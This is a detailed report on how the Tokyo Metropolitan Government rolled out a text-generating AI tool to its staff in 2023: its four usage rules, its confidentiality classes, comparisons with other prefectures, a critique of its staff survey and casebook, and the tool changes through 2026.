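# The Tokyo Metropolitan Government's 2023 generative AI guidelines and staff rollout

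## How Tokyo prepared to adopt the tool, April to August 2023

On 23 August 2023 the Tokyo Metropolitan Government began letting its staff use a text-generating AI for office work. The metropolitan government, led by Governor Yuriko Koike, is the prefecture-level authority above the capital's wards, cities, towns and villages. About 50,000 employees were to use the tool to help summarise documents or find ideas for planning proposals, according to *Japan’s Prefectural Governments Adopting or Trialing ChatGPT for Work Purposes*, an article on Nippon.com. The government's Bureau of Digital Services, which runs the shared AI tools, wrote the rules for their use and issued them as "Guidelines for the Use of Text-Generating AI", Version 1.0 (the 2023 guidelines), also dated 23 August.

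Yokosuka, a city in neighbouring Kanagawa Prefecture, had started before Tokyo, with a one-month trial of ChatGPT in April involving roughly 4,000 employees. The Japan Times (2023) called it the first municipality in the country to use the chatbot in its offices. The Nippon.com article lists Tokyo, Fukushima and Tochigi as prefectures that allowed ChatGPT for work, and says 22 more were running trials. Tokyo drew notice mainly for the size of its rollout, which was opening a chatbot to about twelve times as many people as Yokosuka's trial had.

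### The technology and the worry about it

A text-generating AI takes a written instruction, called a prompt, and replies in ordinary language. Its model has processed an enormous amount of text and builds a reply by repeatedly choosing a likely next piece of text. The reply usually reads well, but it can be false because a likely sentence isn't necessarily true. The Tokyo Metropolitan Government's *文章生成AI利活用ガイドライン* (2024) illustrates the process with a stock phrase from Japanese official correspondence, showing a percentage beside each candidate for the next word. This document is Version 2.0 of the guidelines and the fullest account of how the first version came about.

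The more immediate concern for a government was what staff might type in. At an online meeting of Tokyo's municipal IT chiefs on 29 May 2023, the city of Chofu asked which data the AI learns from and how information might leak. According to the Tokyo Metropolitan Government's minutes of the meeting, *第５回東京都・区市町村CIOフォーラム 議事要旨* (2023), a Bureau official replied that the AI learns from the questions people enter, so a confidential detail in one question could appear in an answer to someone else. This was a simplification, because the risk is that the provider keeps the text and trains a later model on it. A chatbot does not normally retrain on each question as it arrives. In either case, the practical precaution for staff is to keep confidential details out of their questions.

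Other prefectures had much the same concerns that spring. Hyogo Prefecture's *ChatGPT等生成AI活用検討プロジェクトチーム第１回会議* (2023), the slides for its project team's first meeting on 15 May, lists leaks, the collection of personal data, copyright infringement and inaccuracy. Akita Prefecture's *ChatGPT等の生成ＡＩの庁内業務活用に関する検証について* (2023) lists nearly the same risks and schedules tests for June and July.

### The project team

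The Tokyo Metropolitan Government's Bureau of Digital Services set up a project team in April 2023 and gave it three questions: how staff could use generative AI in their work, what environment the government should provide for it, and how the government should deal with leaks and other concerns. The government's one-page summary of the 2023 guidelines, *文章生成AI利活用ガイドライン（概要）*, pairs each question with a chapter of the full guidelines.

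At least one member of the team was a generalist. This official joined the metropolitan government in 2008 and worked in tourism and cultural promotion before helping to write the guidelines, according to a seminar speaker's biography printed by Tokyo's convention and visitors bureau (TCVB, 2024).

In late April the Bureau held its first ideathon, a workshop in which staff propose and try out uses of the tool. It produced about 200 ideas across a wide range of work. The Bureau's staff in general could start using the AI for their own jobs about seven weeks later.

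At the meeting on 29 May, Itabashi Ward asked what secure set-up Tokyo had built and what it cost. The official said the project team was already using Azure OpenAI Service, a Microsoft cloud service that lets organisations use OpenAI's models without the public ChatGPT site, and that the service was set up not to store the team's data. The official added that the cost was small because few people were using it. Itabashi also asked to see the results of the ideathon, but the official said it was hard to answer that on the spot.

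Yokosuka's accounts suggest that the bill would have stayed modest with many more users. *生成AIを使った行政のアップデートへの挑戦*, the city's report on its own project, puts the year's model access charges at 551,539 yen for about 2,300 users.

### Koike's announcement of 13 June

The public learned of the August start through an exchange in the metropolitan assembly. Taku Yamaguchi of the Constitutional Democratic Party asked whether the government would allow generative AI to be used for drafting administrative plans and the answers that officials prepare for the assembly. He wanted any gains from the technology to go back to residents. According to a summary in the assembly's newsletter (Tokyo Metropolitan Assembly, 2023), Koike replied that the government would draw up guidelines, prepare a safe environment and start using generative AI in all bureaus in August. The summary is very brief and does not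 record whether she approved either of the uses Yamaguchi asked about.

Koike told the assembly that ChatGPT "has the potential to greatly transform the way public administration is conducted" and that weighing its good and bad sides would lead to better government, according to The Japan Times. Koike named documents in question-and-answer format as one use and said the government would ask employees for others. Officials told the paper that a project team was testing the tool's efficiency and writing guidelines for it. The Bureau's guidelines open with nearly the same sentence as Koike's about transforming the work of government, so Koike was probably drawing on the team's material.

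Most of this coverage referred to the tool simply as "ChatGPT". The name was imprecise because staff would not use OpenAI's public site, but the Bureau itself describes Azure OpenAI Service as a way of using ChatGPT within Microsoft's cloud.

When Koike gave August as the starting date, the project team had already used the tool, but the Bureau's wider staff were only about to start. The Bureau's trial therefore came too late to have much influence on whether the rollout would happen. Yokosuka, by contrast, ran its wider trial before adopting the tool. Its mayor asked for a study on 29 March, the whole city hall began testing on 20 April, and the city announced the results on 5 June, the day it adopted the tool permanently, according to *横須賀市における生成ＡＩの活用について*, slides by Ota (太田), the head of the city's digital office. Tokyo took longer and spent more of the time on rules.

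### Where "10 minutes a day" came from

In June, The Decoder, a technology news site, ran a headline that presented saving ten minutes a day as an aim of Tokyo's government, but the article itself credits the figure to Yokosuka. The Japan Times report on Koike's announcement also attributes it to Yokosuka, which estimated that continued use could cut working hours by at least about ten minutes a day.

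The figure was therefore another city's projection from its own one-month test, not a Tokyo target or result. The Bureau's trial started only in the middle of that month, so it could hardly have produced the figure. The two stories came a week apart and were easy to confuse, and Government Transformation's *Japan to use ChatGPT as a tool in city government* reported them as one development.

The ten-minute figure needs care even when applied only to Yokosuka, because The Japan Times does not specify whose time it measures. Yokosuka's own report puts the time saved in drafting documents at 22,700 hours a year, an estimate the city derived from usage and interviews, under the conditions of 5 June 2023. Over about 240 working days, that is roughly a minute and a half a day for each of the city's 3,800 staff, or about two and a half minutes for each of the 2,300 who used the tool. Ten minutes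 may well be right for people who write a lot of documents, but on these figures it cannot be an average for the city hall.

The rest of Yokosuka's evidence was encouraging but fairly weak. *ChatGPT×Garoon連携でスケジュール管理*, a presentation by Asaba (浅葉) of the same digital office, reproduces the trial's main findings. About half of the staff had used ChatGPT. Of those who answered the final survey, about 80% said it made work more efficient or that they wanted to keep using it. Around 6% said the answers were mostly inappropriate. About 30% had used it to look things up, which the city considered an unsuitable use.

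### The Bureau trial and the sorting of 103 ideas

From mid-June, about 300 employees of the Bureau of Digital Services used the AI in their work. In late June they took part in a second ideathon, which built on the first and gathered about 200 more ideas that were closer to daily tasks. Working in groups, they picked the 103 that looked most usable. The project team then sorted these by type and judged which types suited a government office.

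| Type of use | Ideas | What it covers | Team's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating ideas | 61 | Thinking a problem through in dialogue, inventing a typical user for a planned service, suggesting digital tools | Suitable |
| Writing | 19 | Summaries, rewording, translation, first drafts | Suitable |
| Macros and code | 10 | Small programs that automate spreadsheets and similar software | Suitable |
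| Search and other uses | 13 | Looking up recent facts or facts that must be exact; arithmetic | Unsuitable |

Most of the prompts that the Bureau later published from its staff workshops are for small tasks. They include requests for a one-minute greeting to open a tax class for ten- and eleven-year-olds, five names for a start-up contest, and an Excel macro that puts the cursor back in the first cell of every sheet.

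The guidelines illustrate the unsuitable uses with a question about who was prime minister of Japan in July 2023. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model on Azure OpenAI Service, answered Yoshihide Suga, who had left office in 2021. Version 2.0 of the guidelines also shows a correct answer to the same kind of question, from a 2024 tool that combined a newer model with web search. The team had therefore judged search unsuitable partly because the model had no access to current information, a limit that a different product could remove. The newer tool still got an arithmetic task wrong. When asked to make up at least 406 yen with the fewest stamps from a given set, it proposed a 48-yen stamp, which was not in the set and does not exist.

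The sorting is decent evidence of what a group of interested officials thought of doing with a chatbot in the summer of 2023. Nearly six in ten of the selected ideas were about thinking up options, where a poor suggestion does little harm because the reader can discard it. The sorting also exposed a misunderstanding early, since thirteen of the ideas that staff had chosen as promising involved using the chatbot as a reference work. Yokosuka had found the same habit in its survey, although a share of users can't be compared with a share of ideas.

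The tally of ideas is much weaker as a guide to how 50,000 people would use the tool, or to how well it works. Each idea counts equally, whether it describes a task that a whole division does every morning or one that nobody would repeat. The ideas also came only from staff in the department responsible for digital services. The line between the types is blurred, too. The Bureau's published examples of generating ideas include a request for the cyberattacks to guard against this year, with real cases if there are any, which is effectively a search for recent facts.

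The team also did not publish a score for the quality of the answers. Its analysis of the 103 ideas found that similar prompts could produce different answers and that it helped to spell out the background and the request. The Tokyo Metropolitan Government built its advice on prompts around these findings. The government's account of the Bureau trial does not include how often the 300 participants used the tool, an error rate or an estimate of time saved. Its first figures on any of these come from a staff survey in October, after the rollout.

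Four outside experts commented on the draft of the 2023 guidelines. Atsushi Okada was a partner at the law firm Mori Hamada & Matsumoto and a member of the national government's AI Strategy Council. Yukihiko Okada was a professor at the University of Tsukuba who led the service engineering division of its AI centre. Yusuke Takagi was president of the company Jidoshori, and Hiroshi Maruyama held posts at the consumer goods maker Kao and the AI company Preferred Networks. The guidelines include thanks to all four by name but no record of what they advised, so their influence on the Bureau's four rules for staff can't be traced. Tokyo evidently valued Atsushi Okada's help, because he joined the AI strategy council it formed in December 2024. The Tokyo Metropolitan Government's *AI戦略策定に向けた論点整理* (2025), which set out the issues for that council, lists him among its seven members.

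## The tool and the four rules of August 2023

In August 2023, employees had to submit an application form and take an e-learning course before they could use the AI. The Tokyo Metropolitan Government set both conditions in its summary of the 2023 guidelines and told staff to use only the shared tool that the Bureau had built on Azure OpenAI Service. The 50,000 employees in the news reports were therefore the people who could apply, and not all of them had a working chatbot on the first day.

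### From prompt to reply

An official who needs a short greeting to open a briefing, for example, types the instruction into an input screen on a work computer. The text goes through an API, a channel that lets programs exchange data, to Azure OpenAI Service, where OpenAI's model writes a reply. The reply appears on the official's screen, and the official presses a button to confirm and save it.

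In January 2024 the Tokyo Metropolitan Government described the tool's limits in its casebook, a collection of 34 example uses with prompts. The model was GPT-3.5-Turbo, and its training data ended in September 2021. A user could send up to five prompts in a row, so the Bureau advised staff to put one instruction in each prompt and to split up complicated jobs. One example uses all five to rewrite a ministry's web page on digital reform for a fourth-grader. The user asks for a summary, then for half the length, then for textbook vocabulary without the words "digital" and "data". The user has to repeat the request about those two words in the fourth prompt, and uses the fifth to remove two policy jargon terms.

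The Bureau assured staff that the service did not use their input for training or store it on the server. Municipal IT chiefs had raised the worry about training in May. The assurance about storage depended on an opt-out, which suggests that the service would otherwise have kept the text.

Microsoft most likely kept no record of the conversations, while Tokyo kept its own copy. The diagram of the Azure tool in Version 2.0 of the guidelines includes a database that saves prompts and answers, and the tool already had a save button in January 2024. The guidelines' chapter on the tool does not specify how long Tokyo kept any such copy or who could read it.

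Staff were not allowed to get around the tool's limits by using a chatbot on their own phones. Tokyo's cybersecurity policy forbids them to use unapproved generative AI for work, or to use any generative AI for work on a private device. The Tokyo Metropolitan Government warns in Version 2.0 that a breach can lead to disciplinary action, so an official who used ChatGPT at home for work would risk discipline even if they pasted in only a harmless public web page. Its explanations of the four rules mention no penalty, even for failing to label an AI-written notice.

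### The rules as first issued

The summary of Version 1.0 gives the four rules in brief:

1. Do not enter personal information or other highly confidential information.
2. Take full care over copyright, and check for problems.
3. Always check the basis of an answer yourself.
4. If you use an answer outside the government unchanged, state that you have done so.

The casebook repeats the four rules with small differences in wording. The longer explanations come from Version 2.0 because the Bureau has replaced the original text, even in its early upload, 東京都デジタルサービス局's *ai_guideline* (2023). That slide deck is dated 21 August 2023 but now contains the revised guidelines of April 2024.

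This report therefore relies on the later version for the disciplinary warning, the table of confidentiality classes, the examples of risky copyright prompts, the wording of the label and the stamp problem described below. Some of this material is probably older. For example, the answer naming the wrong prime minister came from GPT-3.5 Turbo and concerned July 2023, so it very likely appeared in the first version too.

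### What staff could enter

Tokyo's cybersecurity policy sorts information into three classes. Confidentiality A covers information equivalent to secret documents. The examples in Version 2.0 are personal data, contract matters, and lawsuits and appeals. Confidentiality B covers information that is not secret but that the government does not intend to publish immediately. It includes internal notices, planning papers that have not been through the formal decision procedure, and an office's routine procedures and results. Confidentiality C covers everything else, such as information already on Tokyo's website.

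Under Version 2.0, staff could enter class B and C information in the approved tool but never class A. The casebook is good evidence that the original rules set the same limit, because one of its sample prompts, for writing a test on the guidelines, describes the confidentiality rule simply as a ban on class A.

The Bureau kept class A information out of the tool despite the two assurances because the AI was an outside service. Its security depended on the provider, so some risk of a leak remained. The Bureau accepted that risk for internal papers but not for residents' personal data.

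A resident's complaint with the sender's name on it is class A. An official who wants the tool's help with the reply has to describe the problem without identifying the resident. Deleting the name may not be enough, since an address or unusual circumstances can still identify someone. The explanation of the rule in Version 2.0 does not cover how much detail to remove.

A casebook example about rejecting a company's proposal comes close to this problem. The user types a blunt note to "Tokyo Taro", a placeholder name, and gets back a polite business email. The Bureau tells readers to replace the marked part of each prompt with their own details. An official who did so literally would enter a real person's name and possibly contract information. The safe course is to leave the placeholder in the prompt and add the real name to the finished email.

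A plan to merge two service counters that is still awaiting a formal decision is class B, and an official may ask the AI to look for weaknesses in it. If the file also contains a contractor's quotation, the quotation is contract information and belongs in class A. Officials therefore have to check a file's contents, including attachments, rather than rely on the document type.

A published web page is class C and raises no confidentiality problem. It can still raise a copyright problem, because publishing a text does not give everyone the right to reuse it.

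### Kanagawa's stricter line

Kanagawa Prefecture issued its own rules, *神奈川県生成 AI の利用ガイドライン*, on 25 August 2023, two days after Tokyo. They cover a similar set-up, in which the provider did not train on what staff typed. But the system logged their input for a certain period, and Kanagawa gave this as the reason for its restrictions.

Kanagawa Prefecture staff had to word each prompt so that nobody could tell it concerned Kanagawa. For example, "You are a Kanagawa Prefecture employee" became "You are a prefectural employee". The prefecture advised staff to draft prompts in a notepad and check them before pasting them in. It also showed them how to remove personal details, by changing a man in his fifties from a named city, ward and neighbourhood to a man in his fifties living in the prefecture. Kanagawa barred all unpublished information, including information it planned to publish later.

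| Material | Tokyo's class | Tokyo's tool | Kanagawa's tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| A resident's complaint with a name | A | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| A plan awaiting a formal decision | B | Allowed | Not allowed |
| A published web page | C | Allowed | Allowed if the wording hides the link to Kanagawa |

Tokyo gave nearly the opposite advice on wording prompts. The Bureau told staff to state their position, purpose and background clearly, because the project team had found that specific prompts worked better. In one prompt from the casebook, the user tells the AI that it works in Tokyo's welfare bureau, gives it the ratio of job openings to applicants in care work (7.20 in Tokyo against 3.74 nationally), and asks for a plan to lower Tokyo's ratio. Kanagawa officials could not have entered the equivalent figures under their prefecture's name.

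Kanagawa's rule offers some protection if a log leaks, since a stranger could not immediately tell which prefecture a prompt was about. This protection is fairly weak because local details can identify the prefecture. The rule also has a drawback, as Kanagawa Prefecture itself warns staff that vague questions get vague answers. For published information, Tokyo's approach looks better because there is little to hide. The choice is harder for unpublished plans. Tokyo's prompts could be more useful, but if Microsoft's no-storage setting failed, anyone reading them would know whose plans they were.

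### Copyright

Under the copyright rule, staff must not enter prompts likely to produce text resembling an existing work, and they must check carefully that an answer does not resemble one before publishing it. Version 2.0 gives two examples of risky prompts: asking for text that imitates a particular author's work, and pasting in a work to get something similar. Typing an author's name or a title does not necessarily infringe copyright. The main risk is using output that matches or resembles someone else's work.

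This is difficult to check because the official does not know which texts the model learned from and may not recognise a borrowed passage. Version 2.0 tells staff to investigate before publication but gives no method for checking text. Kanagawa Prefecture recommends an internet search and, for slogans, a search of the national trademark database, where the term "ME-BYO" returned six registrations. The same advice would have helped Tokyo's staff, since the casebook includes an example of writing slogans.

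### Checking the answer

In Version 2.0 of its guidelines, the Tokyo Metropolitan Government explains that the AI's answers need checking because their natural wording makes them feel correct, even though they may be out of date or biased. The Bureau's examples of failure are useful because the failures had different causes.

GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the wrong prime minister because its training data ended in September 2021, when Yoshihide Suga was still in office. Fumio Kishida took over the following month. The reply correctly added that Suga had succeeded Shinzo Abe in September 2020, but it included no warning that its information might be out of date.

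The technology sometimes produced such a warning. When Kanagawa Prefecture asked ChatGPT about the national government's new measures on the falling birth rate, it replied that its knowledge stopped in September 2021 and suggested official websites. However, an answer without a warning could still be out of date.

The stamp problem illustrates a failure of reasoning. The Bureau asked for at least 406 yen in postage using the fewest stamps, from denominations of 120, 94, 84, 63 and 1 yen. Three stamps can make at most 3 × 120 = 360 yen, so the answer needs at least four. The solution in Version 2.0 is four 120-yen stamps, which make 480 yen.

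Other sets of four also work. The cheapest is two 120-yen stamps and two 84-yen stamps:

2 × 120 + 2 × 84 = 408 yen

This overpays by 2 yen, where the Bureau's solution overpays by 74. Both are correct, because the question asked only for the fewest stamps.

The faulty reply came from Microsoft Copilot, a tool based on GPT-4 that Tokyo adopted in April 2024. It began with three 120-yen stamps and a 46-yen stamp, rejected the 46-yen stamp because none exists, and ruled out a 47-yen stamp as well. It then proposed a 48-yen stamp, which doesn't exist either. The Bureau says the AI goes wrong when a request has no single answer. That explanation is incomplete, because any of the valid sets would have been acceptable. The model found the right number of stamps but stopped applying the list of denominations partway through.

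Errors in ordinary office work are harder to spot. In one casebook example, the AI proofread a transcript in which "all bureaus" had become "all songs", which sounds the same in Japanese. The AI changed it to "the whole company", which reads well but is wrong for a government, and the user had to correct it in the next prompt.

Another example is a request for a plan for a five-day study trip to Denmark. The AI's plan has the official visiting the welfare department of オーフス on the third day and アールハス on the fourth, which appear to be two Japanese spellings of Aarhus. The Bureau notes beside the example that the AI failed to produce the hourly schedule requested and that staff must check the plan's accuracy, but it does not mention the repeated city.

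The rule also depends on the user being able to judge the answer. Tokyo's project team considered spreadsheet macros a suitable use, but Kanagawa Prefecture advised against programming because testing the code takes specialist knowledge. An official who cannot read code can try a macro on a copy of a file, but may miss a fault that appears only with other data. Translations into a language the official reads poorly pose a similar problem. Tokyo leaves the check to the individual user, whereas Chiba City (千葉市), east of Tokyo, requires more than one employee to check an AI answer before using it in a document.

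### When to add a label

Staff who use an AI-generated answer unchanged outside the government must disclose that AI wrote it. The label in Version 2.0 is "文章生成AIにより作成", or "created by text-generating AI". The Bureau gives translations and summaries as typical cases and says the label lets readers know whether a person or an AI wrote the text.

The word "unchanged" makes the labelling rule hard to apply consistently. Suppose the AI writes a 200-character notice for residents and an official replaces one word. Read literally, the rule no longer requires a label, although the AI wrote almost all of the notice. A cautious official might label it anyway, but a colleague might not.

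The Bureau's advice widens the gap. On the page that lists the four rules, the casebook tells staff not to use answers as they are, but to check them and edit them where necessary. An office that always edited its drafts would rarely have to label anything, however much of the text came from the AI. The rule would apply mainly to the text that staff had worked on least, and readers could not assume that a person had written an unlabelled document.

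Chiba City has a broader rule. Its staff must correct an AI answer where necessary before using it, and they must label the document whenever they use the answer externally, even if they have corrected it. This is clearer for readers, but a lightly corrected translation could carry the same label as a speech that an official has largely rewritten.

Neither rule deals well with spoken words. Taku Yamaguchi had asked in June whether officials would use AI to draft answers for the metropolitan assembly. If they did, and a senior official read the draft aloud with a few changes, Tokyo's rule would not require anyone to tell the assembly that AI had drafted the answer.

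## What staff reported in the first months of use

The Bureau of Digital Services surveyed staff online from 20 to 31 October 2023, two months after the launch. It received 4,072 responses, about 8% of the roughly 50,000 employees who could apply for access. According to the Tokyo Metropolitan Government's January 2024 casebook, 66% of users said the tool made their work more efficient, 73% said it saved time, 63% said it improved the quality of their work, and 82% wanted to keep using it.

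Users turned to the tool mostly for brainstorming and drafting, the two largest categories among the 103 ideas for using it that the Bureau's staff had picked in June. One respondent who used to gather colleagues to brainstorm now asked the AI instead, which seemed to have cut out some needless meetings. Another found it much easier to write a section chief's greeting for a council with the AI's help than from scratch.

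One respondent praised the tool for answering questions about Windows and Office settings accurately and far faster than a search engine, although the Bureau had classed looking things up as an unsuitable use. Both views are reasonable, because users can immediately test an answer about a software setting, but have no similar way to notice that the tool has given the wrong name for the prime minister.

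### What the percentages count

All four percentages leave out staff who had not used the tool or had hardly used it. Leaving out people who never opened it makes sense because they had no effect to report, but this also removes anyone who tried it once or twice, found it useless and gave up. Including those people would probably have lowered the percentages.

In the casebook's introduction, the Bureau writes that many staff were using the tool and that many others had not started. The overall result depends heavily on how many were in each group. The user shares in this table are invented to show the arithmetic:

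| Hypothetical share of respondents who were users | Users among 4,072 respondents | Users reporting better efficiency (66%) | Share of all respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1,222 | 806 | 20% |
| 50% | 2,036 | 1,344 | 33% |
| 70% | 2,850 | 1,881 | 46% |

Chiba Prefecture, Tokyo's eastern neighbour, surveyed its staff in August 2023 during a trial of generative AI. According to its *生成AIの利用状況に関する全庁アンケート結果*, 158 of the 424 people who replied had used generative AI for work and 266 had not. Among the users, 106 (67%) felt at least somewhat more efficient. That share is almost the same as Tokyo's, but those 106 people were only 25% of everyone who replied. The similar figures don't mean that Tokyo had a similar share of non-users. The surveys also differ in that Chiba counted anyone who had used AI for work during the trial, and its staff used the public services ChatGPT, Bing and Bard.

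The low response rate is a separate problem. The 4,072 people who answered the web survey were a small fraction of the workforce, and those interested in AI may have been more likely to respond. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about two percentage points, but this sample wasn't random. Even if every respondent had been a user, 66% would come to about 2,700 people, or 5% of the 50,000. More staff may have benefited without answering, but the survey didn't measure how many.

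The answers are also personal impressions. The Bureau asked users how many minutes a week the tool saved them, so they had to guess how long the same work would have taken without it. Some may not have subtracted the time they spent on the required checks of the AI's output. The 73% appears to cover everyone who reported any saving, in which case five minutes a week counts as much as two hours. The Bureau did not compare users with similar staff who lacked the tool, or measure output such as the number of drafts completed.

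Wanting to continue is even weaker evidence. If the same users answered both questions, at least 16% of them wanted to keep the tool but did not say it made them more efficient. Some may have valued better quality, and others may have expected the technology to improve.

Estimates from other prefectures give some idea of how large the savings might be. The National Governors' Association (2024), in *『生成ＡＩ利活用検討ワーキングチーム』活動状況報告書*, asked prefectures whether generative AI had saved time or money. Of the 41 that answered, 15 said it had, nine were still checking and 17 did not know. One unnamed prefecture put the saving at 1.3 hours per person a month, and another expected 53.7 hours per employee a year. Assuming 240 working days a year, these equal about four and 13 minutes a day. The higher estimate also came from a staff survey, so it has much the same weakness as Tokyo's figures.

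The October survey may not have been the first. In one of the casebook's sample texts for proofreading, a speaker introduces the results of a questionnaire about the Bureau's June trial, but the sample does not include the results. This is only a hint of an earlier survey, because the Bureau warns that its sample prompts are illustrations and do not necessarily come from real work.

On this evidence, many of the people who kept using the tool found it helpful within two months. That was a fair reason to keep offering it, but it didn't justify estimating the total saving by multiplying an average by 50,000.

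### Why some staff stayed away

Staff who did not use the tool mainly said they did not know which tasks it suited or how to apply to use it. The second problem came from Tokyo's own application procedure, which some staff still had not worked out two months after the launch. Clearer instructions could fix this with fairly little effort.

The other reason, which is harder to deal with, is that an official may know a chatbot can summarise and draft without seeing which part of a particular job it could take over. Other prefectures described the same difficulty in the National Governors' Association's survey. One reported that user numbers had stalled. Another found that only a limited group used the tool, because prompts were difficult to write and staff could not see where it would help.

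Some staff who tried Tokyo's tool were unimpressed. One did not get the answers they hoped for. Another disliked having to switch screens on the work computer and did not find the tool easy enough for casual use. A third, who already used large language models (the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT), thought Tokyo's version was so restricted that it was hard to see how it was useful. That complaint is understandable, given the five-prompt limit and the model's outdated knowledge.

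The Bureau printed these remarks as examples, so they do not show how common each complaint was. They suggest that training could solve only part of the problem, because better prompts might improve the answers but would not remove the extra screen.

### Ideathons in 28 bureaus

Survey respondents asked for help with prompts and for ready-made templates. The Bureau had already held an ideathon for staff of other bureaus in August, which produced about 200 ideas, according to Version 2.0 of the guidelines. After the survey, the Bureau organised two more kinds of workshop.

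The first was for staff who already used the tool actively, whom 27 bureaus had nominated. A lecturer from Algomatic, a company that sells an AI service and training, taught them more about writing prompts, and the participants compared their experiences. Algomatic had a commercial interest in prompt training, but the staff had asked for it themselves.

The second kind of session was mainly for beginners. Staff from the Bureau taught the basics, using the guidelines as a textbook, and participants then discussed possible uses in groups. The schedule listed four bureaus for November, five for December and 19 for January, a total of 28. They included the waterworks, the election commission's secretariat and the office that serves the metropolitan assembly. The Bureau published the list on 30 January, before some of the sessions had taken place.

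Most of these bureaus therefore got their beginners' session more than four months after the tool opened. One participant had not known how to use the AI before the workshop but now planned to try it for ideas and drafting. Another, who had never used generative AI, found it fun. These comments suggest the sessions addressed the right obstacle. But participants gave them just after the training, when enthusiasm is likely to be high, so they are weak evidence of whether people used the tool the following month.

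### The casebook and the trip to Denmark

The Bureau also meant the casebook to help staff who did not know where to start. The Bureau counts 34 examples, which matches the number of pages that show them, but the table of contents lists 26 separate tasks because some run over two or three pages. Seven tasks are about planning and ideas, and five are about publicity. One is an agenda for a one-hour meeting on getting more people to use the chatbot.

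Only one task deals with spreadsheet formulas, which may have been a missed opportunity. In Chiba Prefecture's survey, about 90% of those who used AI to write macros or program code felt more efficient, compared with about 40% of those who used it to gather information about examples elsewhere, though the groups were small.

The plan for a trip to Denmark shows how the Bureau taught staff to write prompts, and that even a careful prompt could guarantee little. The user first tells the AI to act as a Tokyo employee who promotes digital technology in welfare services, and asks it to propose a travel plan of the "highest quality". The user then explains that the official will spend five days visiting Danish public bodies and wants to turn what they learn into a new project for Tokyo.

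The user then sets out the procedure, in which the AI chooses which Danish initiatives to study, decides where to go and draws up a schedule. The user wants routes, travel times and a detailed plan in one-hour steps from 7 a.m. to 6 p.m. Finally, the user asks for a table of the places to visit, the accommodation and the transport.

A full answer would have had 11 hourly entries for each of five days, or 55 in all. The AI produced five rows, one for each day:

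| Day | Visit | Accommodation | Transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Danish welfare ministry | Hotel A | Taxi from the airport |
| 2 | Copenhagen's welfare department | Hotel A | On foot from the hotel |
| 3 | Aarhus's welfare department | Hotel B | Train |
| 4 | Aarhus's welfare department, with the city's name spelled differently | Hotel B | Train |
| 5 | Danish welfare ministry | Hotel A | Taxi to the airport |

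The table has the right columns, but little of the planning is done. It has no travel times, the hotels are placeholders, and the last row lists a hotel for a day that ends at the airport. It also leaves out the initiatives that were supposed to determine the destinations, so the official still can't tell why any of these offices are worth visiting.

The Bureau warns staff to check the plan and suggests asking next what to study at each stop. That could produce some useful questions, but they would be based on a list of destinations that nobody had checked. Staff also could not have asked for one day's schedule at a time within a single conversation, because only four prompts remained after the first and the plan covered five days.

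The Bureau nevertheless advises that the words "highest quality" make an answer more accurate. This example does not support that, because the casebook does not include the same request without the phrase.

Other examples have a similar weakness. In one, a user asks for ways to help older people use digital technology, based on what cities outside Tokyo do, especially those abroad. The Bureau advises that mentioning foreign measures brings fresh ideas. The printed part of the answer names no foreign city, and it recommends classes and support centres, which an official could have thought of without help.

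In another example, the AI is more useful as a critic than as a writer. The user asks whether a social media post might provoke an angry reaction by boasting that Tokyo's digital services are second to none. The AI sensibly warns that the boast is provocative and unsupported. Its rewrite says instead that many users support the services, which also needs evidence. The AI points out that the new version lacks data and recommends adding some, so an official who read the whole reply would know what to look for.

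### Press coverage and the 47-prefecture survey

Press reports at the launch could describe only Tokyo's plans. The Nippon.com article reported them alongside a survey of all 47 prefectures. The editorial staff of ChatGPT Magazine, a site run by the AI and research company Goatman, compiled the survey from information the prefectures had published.

The three prefectures that the survey listed as permitting ChatGPT for work were at different stages. According to *Japan's Prefectural Governments Adopting or Trialing ChatGPT for Work Purposes*, Fukushima had notified its employees in June that they could use ChatGPT for drafting and planning. Tochigi had announced full use from September, and Tokyo had just opened its shared tool.

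The article also describes a divide between east and west. Use was spreading in Tohoku and Kanto, while many prefectures in Kansai and Kyushu were still considering it or had not disclosed their position. Some of that divide could come from differences in disclosure, since a prefecture could have been running a trial without announcing it.

The National Governors' Association asked prefectures directly and found wider adoption. By 16 November 2023, 29 of the 43 in its survey had adopted generative AI and another ten were testing it. By the end of April 2024, 36 had adopted it, and 24 of those had made it available to all staff, as Tokyo had done with its chatbot eight months earlier.

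These surveys count governments that allowed AI rather than employees who used it. The 50,000 in the launch coverage is not a count of users either. The Tokyo Metropolitan Government later gave the national internal affairs ministry a timeline of the project. It lists the launch, the October survey and the casebook, but no number of registered or active users for any of those dates.

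## How the tools and rules changed, April 2024 to December 2026

In April 2024, eight months after the launch, the Bureau of Digital Services gave staff a different chatbot, Microsoft Copilot, which combined OpenAI's GPT-4 model with results from Microsoft's Bing search engine. The Tokyo Metropolitan Government explained in Version 2.0 of its guidelines, issued the same month, that more convenient and secure services had appeared. The Bureau kept the Azure OpenAI Service tool, by then running GPT-4, for staff who could not use Copilot.

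Copilot could look up current facts, which the 2023 tool could not. It also listed the web pages behind an answer, so staff could start their checks there, though the Bureau warned that it could not vouch for those pages. Version 2.0 still classed search as an unsuitable use, even though the same page showed Copilot's correct answer about the prime minister, so the Bureau seems to have updated its advice more slowly than the tool.

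Getting access may have become simpler too, since Version 2.0 mentions the training course but not the application form. Staff had to check for a green "protected" mark on the Copilot screen before typing anything.

In March 2025 the Bureau added Microsoft 365 Copilot, which works inside Outlook, Teams, Word and Excel. An official can ask it to summarise an email without copying the text into a separate chatbot. This addresses a complaint from one respondent to the 2023 survey about having to switch screens.

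### The Generative AI Platform (A1)

Both Copilots are Microsoft products that Tokyo uses with little modification. Tokyo built the third shared tool, the Generative AI Platform, through GovTech Tokyo, a foundation it set up outside the government in July 2023. At the foundation, metropolitan officials who know the administrative work pair up with software specialists. The foundation grew from 21 people at its start to 322 in April 2026, and about six in ten came from the private sector, according to GovTech Tokyo's *統合年次報告2025-2026* (2026).

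During 2024 the foundation tested generative AI with 20 of Tokyo's municipalities. It concluded that the technology needed a clear "Usage Design" for public-sector work, according to *Boosting frontline capacity and increasing "You Time" at GovTechTokyo*, a GovTech Tokyo writer's post for the London Office of Technology and Innovation (LOTI). In December 2024 the foundation announced plans to build a platform for the metropolitan bureaus and the municipalities. Jiji Press' *Tokyo Govt. Builds Infrastructure to Expand Use of Generative AI* (2026) gives efficiency and concern about labour shortages as the motives.

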